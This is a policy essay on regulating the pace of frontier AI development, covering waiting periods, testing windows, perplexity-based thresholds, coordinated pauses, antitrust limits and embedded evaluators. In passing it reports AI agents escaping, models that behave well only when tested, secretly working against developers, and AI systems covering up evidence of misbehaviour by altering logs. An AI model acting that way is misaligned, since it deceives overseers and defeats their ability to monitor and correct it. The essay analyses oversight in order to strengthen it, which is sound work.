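In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to agree on safety protocols. Amodei declined to sign, according to Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, and the developers did not pause. That May, according to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, OpenAI's leaders suggested a milder alternative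 in which developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows. The leaders thought that stopping altogether would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then.

The letter set a minimum length for the pause but no test for when to end it. Developers could have waited six months and resumed without understanding their models any better.

Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 outlines a law that, according to Parekh, would have five principles and cover only companies at or near the frontier.

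1. Risk assessment: developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators: every developer would have to admit them, much as banks admit supervisors.
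4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Pacing: beyond certain capability thresholds, regulators could stop the training or use of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He adds, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

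Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says the plan depends on a regulator whom nobody supervises, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out.

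The second half of Le Pogam's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a start-up far from the frontier would not have to follow the rules, though one that was catching up would. The first half applies mainly to the second and fifth principles, which require officials to judge whether a model is safe enough, while a fixed wait requires less judgement.

Only the fourth principle guarantees a number of days. The second and third give outsiders access, and none of the five reserves staff or computing power for studying models.

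### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker. The wait itself would not stop a developer from selling the model or building the next one with human researchers and older models. Safety work with the new model could begin as soon as the developer approved it for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

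Suppose a developer finishes a model every 56 days, OpenAI's median release interval, and every model has to wait before it can do capability research. The table shows which model could do that research during each cycle. In the first row, the wait is as long as Anthropic's trial.

| Wait | Share of the 56-day interval | Newest model allowed to do capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 25% | The latest for 42 days, the one before it for 14 |
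| 60 days | 107% | One generation behind the latest for 52 days, two behind for 4 |
| 90 days | 161% | One generation behind the latest for 22 days, two behind for 34 |

The percentages also imply that, with a 90-day wait, the AI that helps build new models would be an average of 1.61 generations behind the latest one.

A legal wait could therefore end after the developer has released a newer model. Whether it does depends partly on when the wait begins. If it begins at the end of training and the model goes on sale four weeks later, a 60-day wait ends 32 days after the release, 24 days before the successor goes on sale. A 90-day wait ends six days after the successor goes on sale.

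A wait gives a developer some reason to do more safety research with its best model, but does not require it to study the model. A legally required wait would lead to more study if the developer had to publish what it had tested and found before the wait could end. An agency could then extend the wait if an important finding remained unexplained, which is a better reason than general unease.

The definition of "much more capable" matters as much as the number of days. If only every third model counted, the interval would be 168 days, and a 60-day wait would cover 36% of it and a 90-day wait 54%. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and an agency would have to decide whether to count them as one advance or four.

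Developers could exploit a loose definition by improving their models in small steps. Suppose a model must wait if it scores at least five points higher than the last one. A developer could then release five models, each four points better than the last, and gain 20 points without waiting. The rule should therefore compare each new model with the best one that has completed a wait. The second of the five models would then be eight points ahead and would have to wait.

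Some other ways around the rule are harder to block.

- A developer could keep a model officially in training while an almost finished version helped with research.
- It could have the new model write training data during the permitted safety work, then use the data to improve an older model that is free to do capability research.
- It could label capability research as safety research.
- Rivals could buy access to the model and use it in their own research while its developer had to wait, unless the law also covered models bought from others.

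A developer could also comply with the rule and still defeat part of its purpose. With a 90-day wait, it might combine two 56-day steps into one 112-day step. The wait would then cover only 80% of the interval, and researchers would never see the intermediate model.

### Minimum testing windows

A minimum testing window would give testers a fixed time with a model before its developer could release it, or ideally before employees began to use it widely. Meanwhile, the developer could keep building the next model, and could even use the model being tested to help.

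The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to such a rule. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for giving evaluation teams adequate time, and suggests that 20 working days is enough for most kinds of serious risk. That is four weeks, or half of a 56-day release interval. Of the OpenAI models that METR tested before release in 2025, only GPT-5 met that standard.

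Four weeks may be enough for familiar tests, but GPT-4's testers needed eight weeks to find some of its dangerous capabilities. A law could require four weeks for a small update and eight for a new generation. This would create the same problem as a waiting period, because developers would have a reason to call every model a small update.

A testing window supports study more directly than a waiting period, because people outside the product team have the model and expect to examine it. But the developer could count weeks when testers had only an early version, or have ten testing groups share one slow connection. The rule should count only the time when testers have working access to a nearly final version, and should guarantee them a minimum amount of use.

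Restarting the testing period after every change may discourage developers from fixing faults. If testers find a fault on day 25 of 28, repairing it means another 28 days of testing, so the developer may prefer to argue that the fault is harmless. Adding one week for retesting instead would keep most of the benefit and discourage repairs less.

### Thresholds that require proven safeguards

In the essay that OpenAI published on 30 November, its leaders also propose shared limits, but theirs would restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they passed each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder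 to monitor.

OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, and lower is better. For example, if a text has four tokens, a model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The negative natural logarithms of these numbers are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and their average, about 0.805, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^0.805, or about 2.24, which is equivalent to the average uncertainty of a choice between 2.24 equally likely tokens.

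The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% over this period. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be.

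He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Below the limit, developers could train and sell whatever they liked.

This could direct a lot of effort to study. A developer that wanted to pass the limit would have a commercial reason to solve the monitoring problem, and to solve it first. But the effort would go mainly to whatever the milestone required. If the milestone required only good monitoring, research on sycophancy or bad medical advice might gain nothing. Developers might also wait to copy a rival's solution, so each should have to show that the safeguard works on its own models.

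Perplexity is hard to compare between developers, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that developers split text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) and others point out. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for both. If one developer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap comes only from how the text was split, but it is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76.

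Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggests using such a measure, bits per byte. Both models in the example would score 0.29. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's method of splitting text into tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

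Scores in bits per byte would still depend on what each model was trained on. OpenAI's test data is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on more code would therefore probably score better, even if it were no more capable at other tasks. A neutral body could hold a secret collection of many kinds of text and test every developer's models on it. That would make it harder for a developer to stay within the limit by leaving code out of pretraining and adding it later.

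Pachocki's other caveats concern the measure itself.

- Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, so a score cannot tell a regulator which danger to test for. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.
- Perplexity misses gains made after pretraining, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time.
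- No model can reach a score of zero, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement in perplexity may mean a large gain in capability, so equally spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps.

The caveat about later training is probably the most serious for a binding rule. Developers that reached the limit could move their computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. OpenAI intends to use other evaluations as well, and the rule would have to rely heavily on them.

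The proposal is also unfinished. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit. It relies on agreement between developers, whereas Amodei wants thresholds in law, though he has welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one.

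Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, observed in 2024 that the promises in companies' safety frameworks were often vague and preliminary. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that companies should try these frameworks early and keep revising them, because waiting for mature research could take decades. This is a good reason not to write a figure such as 0.70 permanently into law. But Anthropic later used a revision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause, so an outside body should have to approve any change that loosens a shared threshold.

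### Budget shares

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Such a rule would limit how much a developer could spend on other research, but not how soon it could release a model.

By Epoch AI's estimate, a third of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 would have been about $1.7 billion, more than three times the estimated cost of the final training runs. A developer's safety budget would also grow with the company, unlike the one OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. But the developer might struggle to find enough good researchers, and could spend the money on large experiments that aren't very useful.

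A required share is easy to game because so much work counts as both safety and model building. In the illustrative ledger of 100 staff, 30 people already work on study under the generous count, so the developer would need only four more to reach a third. Under the strict count, it has 15 and would need 19 more. The call by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues is even broader than the generous count because it includes research on training safer future models. A rule meant to increase the study of existing models would need its own, smaller share, based on the strict count, with separate figures for staff and computing power.

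More money does not always speed up the study of a model, because some slow experiments have to run one after another. A developer could spend a third of its budget on safety and still release the model before those experiments finished.

### Pauses triggered by failed tests

A threshold requires developers to prove that it is safe to continue, while a triggered pause lets them continue until a test fails. Alaga and Schuett described a triggered pause called coordinated pausing in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who then pause related work. They study the capability, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions.

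Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of pausing. Pausing could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, or developers could sign an agreement to pause. A single auditor could test every developer's models, or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

Coordinated pausing does not restrict developers until something goes wrong, then directs their effort to a specific danger. In September, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models while its rivals carried on. Under coordinated pausing, if an agent's escape had counted as a failed test, those rivals would have had to stop similar work and check whether their own agents could escape too.

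The scheme also makes it less important that every developer tests well. Suppose three developers' models share a dangerous capability, and each developer independently has a 60% chance of finding it. One discovery is enough to stop all three, and the chance that at least one developer makes it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But a developer loses time if it finds the capability, so the rule also gives each a reason to look less carefully. If each developer's chance of finding it falls to 30%, the chance that at least one does falls to about 66%. Independent testers who choose their own tests would reduce this incentive, as would a penalty for faults that a developer should have found.

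A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them and so never trigger a pause. Incidents in real use should therefore also count towards a pause. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would be a step towards this. It would require companies to report incidents to the government and set up a formal procedure for responding, with measures from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Mandiner does not mention any duty for rivals to pause as well. Ted Lieu, who defended the bill, complained that the Commerce Department had been forced to use an export law to temporarily hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

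### Matching the rule to the shortage

No single rule supplies time, resources and access together, so the choice depends on what is missing.

| What is short | Rule to consider first | Detail that matters most | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time before release | Minimum testing window | The clock starts with a nearly final version | Staff and computing power |
| Calendar time before a model helps to build its successors | Waiting period | Small improvements add up towards the definition of a more capable model | Any duty to study the model |
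| Calendar time to make safeguards catch up with capability | Capability threshold | The measure includes gains from post-training | Study of faults that the threshold ignores |
| Calendar time to investigate a newly found danger | Triggered pause | Outsiders choose some of the tests | Study of dangers that no test reveals |
| Staff and computing power | Budget share | A strict definition of studying existing models | Time for slow experiments |
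| Outside access | Embedded evaluators, or a testing window with guaranteed use | Outsiders can choose what to examine | Study by the developer's own staff |

If outside testers have only days with a model, a testing window is the most direct remedy, and four weeks with full access would be a reasonable start. If a developer's own researchers lack chips, they first need a reserved share of them, because a longer window would mostly give them more time to wait for chips. A 60-day wait becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the research.

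## Making a shared rule hold

A shared rule gives developers more time to study existing models only if rivals accept it, the law allows it, and someone can detect violations. It also has to hold despite competition from developers that never agreed to it.

### Getting rivals to commit

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argues that industry, governments and society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down now.

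The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. They disagree about whether and how to use such tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate now to slow the race.

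John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed mainly to create common knowledge, so that each developer knows the others also see a need to coordinate. This could matter because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. But most signatories cannot commit their employers to anything.

On 12 September, several chief executives and founders responded to Amodei's first pacing essay within hours. Berkowitz (2026) collected their posts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

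| Leader | Position on 12 September | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Slow the rate at which capabilities improve | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "We need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None |

Altman added that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. None of the four promised a specific number of weeks for testing. A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

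David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them. Both companies have since delayed some of their work, which partly answers him, but a developer can reverse its own delay at any time.

A pledge that takes effect only once enough rivals have signed would protect a developer from being the only one to slow down. Suppose each of the five frontier developers independently has an 80% chance of signing. The chance that all five sign is then about 33%, and the chance that at least four sign is about 74%. Requiring only four signatures makes the pledge much more likely to take effect, but may leave one developer free to race. Either version would also be an agreement between competitors about their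 products, which US competition law restricts.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts apply the Act in one of two ways. They treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning without examining their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

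A court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the agreement has no other purpose, a safety argument probably won't make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The form of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, and the second is much easier to defend.

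Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. Sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques resembles sharing cybersecurity information, which the US competition agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development is much riskier. The following rough guide applies these distinctions to study time.

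| Arrangement | Likely position under US competition law |
|---|---|
| One developer decides to test its model for eight weeks | Lawful, because it has agreed nothing with a rival |
| Developers share faults, attack methods or defences | Low risk if they leave out commercial plans |
| Developers do joint safety research but set their own schedules | Usually defensible |
| Developers agree on a minimum testing window | Uncertain, because it affects release dates |
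| Developers agree to slow capability gains | High risk |
| A law makes every developer wait | No agreement between rivals needed |

A promising arrangement can still go wrong if developers tell one another when their tests will end, because this also reveals when they can release their models. An outside assessor could hold the schedules instead and tell developers only whether each of them had kept to the rule.

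Amodei and OpenAI appear to disagree about whether they need legal protection to discuss safety. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk. Lehane is probably right that companies can discuss faults and defences without a waiver. They do need a waiver, or a law, to discuss how fast each of them may develop AI.

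Officials have offered developers little beyond meetings. In September, Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting but that nobody had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

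The phrase "moat-digging" in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He thinks everyone should be "deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep out challengers. His predecessor Lina Khan argues that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products.

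A narrower exemption may be easier to pass. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt the sharing of threat information between AI developers. The bill would help developers warn one another about an attack but, as described, wouldn't let them agree on a testing window.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public this year what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One of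 them pointed out that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

Several of these experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Developers could test this with little effort by submitting a plan for a four-week testing window. A favourable letter would not fully protect them, because private parties and states could still sue, and agency guidance can persuade a court but doesn't bind it.

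### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators avoid the antitrust problem because a developer can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals. The approach is based on bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, with broad access to data, processes and staff.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those its own risk teams have. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information, and details of how Anthropic designs its models.

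Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval before they publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR, the only organisation in the top tier, can also publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that this arrangement followed concern about developers' influence over independent reviews.

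Anthropic can't veto a METR report, but it can remove information in categories set in advance. METR is allowed to say whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are fairly strong, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative in its study of AI research speed.

OpenAI has followed only in part. Its agreements of 16 November cover narrower projects by four assessors.

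| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Continuing | Four months for Apollo Research, about six weeks at first for Transluce |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | One agreed topic or more for each assessor |
| Contact with staff | Much like a colleague's | OpenAI limits whom assessors can speak to |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove some categories | Differs by assessor |

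A six-person team from Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The scope of a second METR project, on monitoring, hasn't been agreed yet. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

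Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, says he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more. Balesni may hold a grievance, but the published terms support his account. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it plans further embedded work.

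Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes similar criticisms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It also reports that after the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers initially got only two days on site, later extended to six. OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so each researcher would have had to read almost 4,000 a day to cover them all. The researchers handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

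Companies have some legitimate reasons to limit access, including security. Earlier this year, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But security concerns don't justify letting OpenAI choose which employees an assessor meets.

Vague terms make such limits easy to hide. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what that means in practice. They propose standard descriptions of types and levels of access, which would let readers see at once that "deep access" at OpenAI differs from employee-level access at Anthropic.

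Even Anthropic's arrangement may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the evaluators will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. If LinkedIn's headcount is roughly right, Anthropic has about 930 employees for every METR evaluator.

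### What an evaluator could verify about study time

Krell's objection is weaker for study time than for safety in general, because finding out when employees first used a model may take an afternoon, while judging whether the model might deceive its developer can take a team months.

| Record | What it could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Saved model versions and access logs | When training ended, when employees first used the model, and when testers received it | Whether anyone studied it in between |
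| Computing logs | How many chip-hours went to jobs labelled as tests or interpretability | Whether the labels are honest |
| Staff lists and project records | Who worked on study, and for how long | How much they learned |
| Test plans and results | Which tests staff finished, shortened or dropped | Whether the plan was hurried from the start |
| Messages and interviews | What reasons managers gave for a release date | What they would have done without a rival |

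Logs are better evidence than answers to an evaluator's questions, because nobody writes them for the evaluator. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written replies and interviews with key employees, all of which the company could select or shape. An evaluator with direct access to the systems can pick a random sample of computing jobs, read the code that ran, and correct any wrong labels.

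The logs also need protection. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and said companies should guard their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An agent that altered a log to hide an escape could also corrupt the record of who used a model and when.

Publication is a further obstacle. Anthropic considers information about its computing power commercially sensitive, so METR might see the exact number of chip-hours spent on study but be unable to publish it. It could perhaps still publish a percentage or state whether the company had met an agreed minimum. None of the four projects at OpenAI covers study time. METR might be able to date the saved versions it can access from one large run, but not count the staff who studied them.

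### Voluntary audits and legal duties

Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, doubts that any of this works without government. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective because the state requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by the company is in a weaker position. He also expects that poorly paid evaluators would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level positions at around $400,000. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the auditor Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

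Money may be easier to secure than authority. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, enough to pay roughly 177 people $400,000 each for a year if it had no other costs. But Anthropic can still end METR's access. METR has nonetheless published unwelcome findings, including some about Anthropic's August risk report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump, all five frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September, adds little authority. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Auditors of internal controls mainly check whether a company follows its own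 procedures, so a developer whose procedures set no minimum time for studying a model could pass the audit after testing for two days.

State law goes further in some respects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but as passed it does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. States can also sue developers, as California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

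OpenAI may defeat these allegations. But a court can compel a company to hand over internal messages and its managers to testify under oath, which no invited evaluator can do. If OpenAI did shorten particular tests, the case could therefore produce better evidence of why than an audit could.

Karpf complains more broadly that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional pledge to pause gives him some support. But since Karpf wrote in September, Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block Anthropic's own models. A company that wanted only to regulate itself would be unlikely to propose such a law.

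Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, fears that an antitrust waiver would let a handful of powerful companies from one country write the rules for everybody. His company competes with them, but the danger is real. For example, the incumbents could allow immediate release of any model no more capable than their own best one and require 90 days of testing for anything better. A newcomer with a better model would then have to wait while they went on selling theirs.

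A public agency could reduce this danger by consulting smaller developers and then setting the limits itself. A standards organisation with open membership could do some of the technical work, such as defining when a testing window starts. Liability would need even less coordination. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests holding AI companies more responsible for the risks they create. In the invented example of two developers, full liability more than doubled study time. But courts act slowly, and a company could go bankrupt before paying for the damage from a catastrophe.

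### Developers outside the rule

The main obstacle in Washington is that President Trump doesn't want a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that on the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Shortly before, he had said the US would not be "putting on brakes". A federal waiting period therefore seems unlikely soon, though some rules about access may still be possible because Trump supports outside auditors.

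Competition with China is a large part of the reason. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise pull ahead. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months, or about 30 weeks. If every American developer delayed each of its next five models by six weeks and Chinese progress continued unchanged, the combined delay would erase the lead.

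However, a rule that allows more time for study need not use up the lead that quickly, because developers can keep building the next model during a testing window and, more slowly, during a waiting period. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they depend partly on copying American models. The objection about China is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against four weeks of testing.

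Amodei ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, followed by a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and then a general slowdown. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent. However, countries could count many missiles by satellite, while a developer can hide an internal research model in an ordinary data centre.

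The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Either government could use the channel to warn the other about an escaped agent, but the channel doesn't commit them to testing models for longer.

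Models that anyone can download are harder to bring under a rule. In September, Xiaomi reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, its best downloadable model, scored 46.3 on a general index run by the company Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The difference in points can't be converted into months of lag, and a model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous. GLM 5.3, for example, built working attacks on Firefox.

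If testers find a fault in Fable 5.2 after its release, Anthropic can change the safeguards or withdraw the model, but Xiaomi can't recall copies of MiMo-V2.6-Pro from other people's computers. Study before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones, but a rule that covers only American frontier developers does not apply to Xiaomi.
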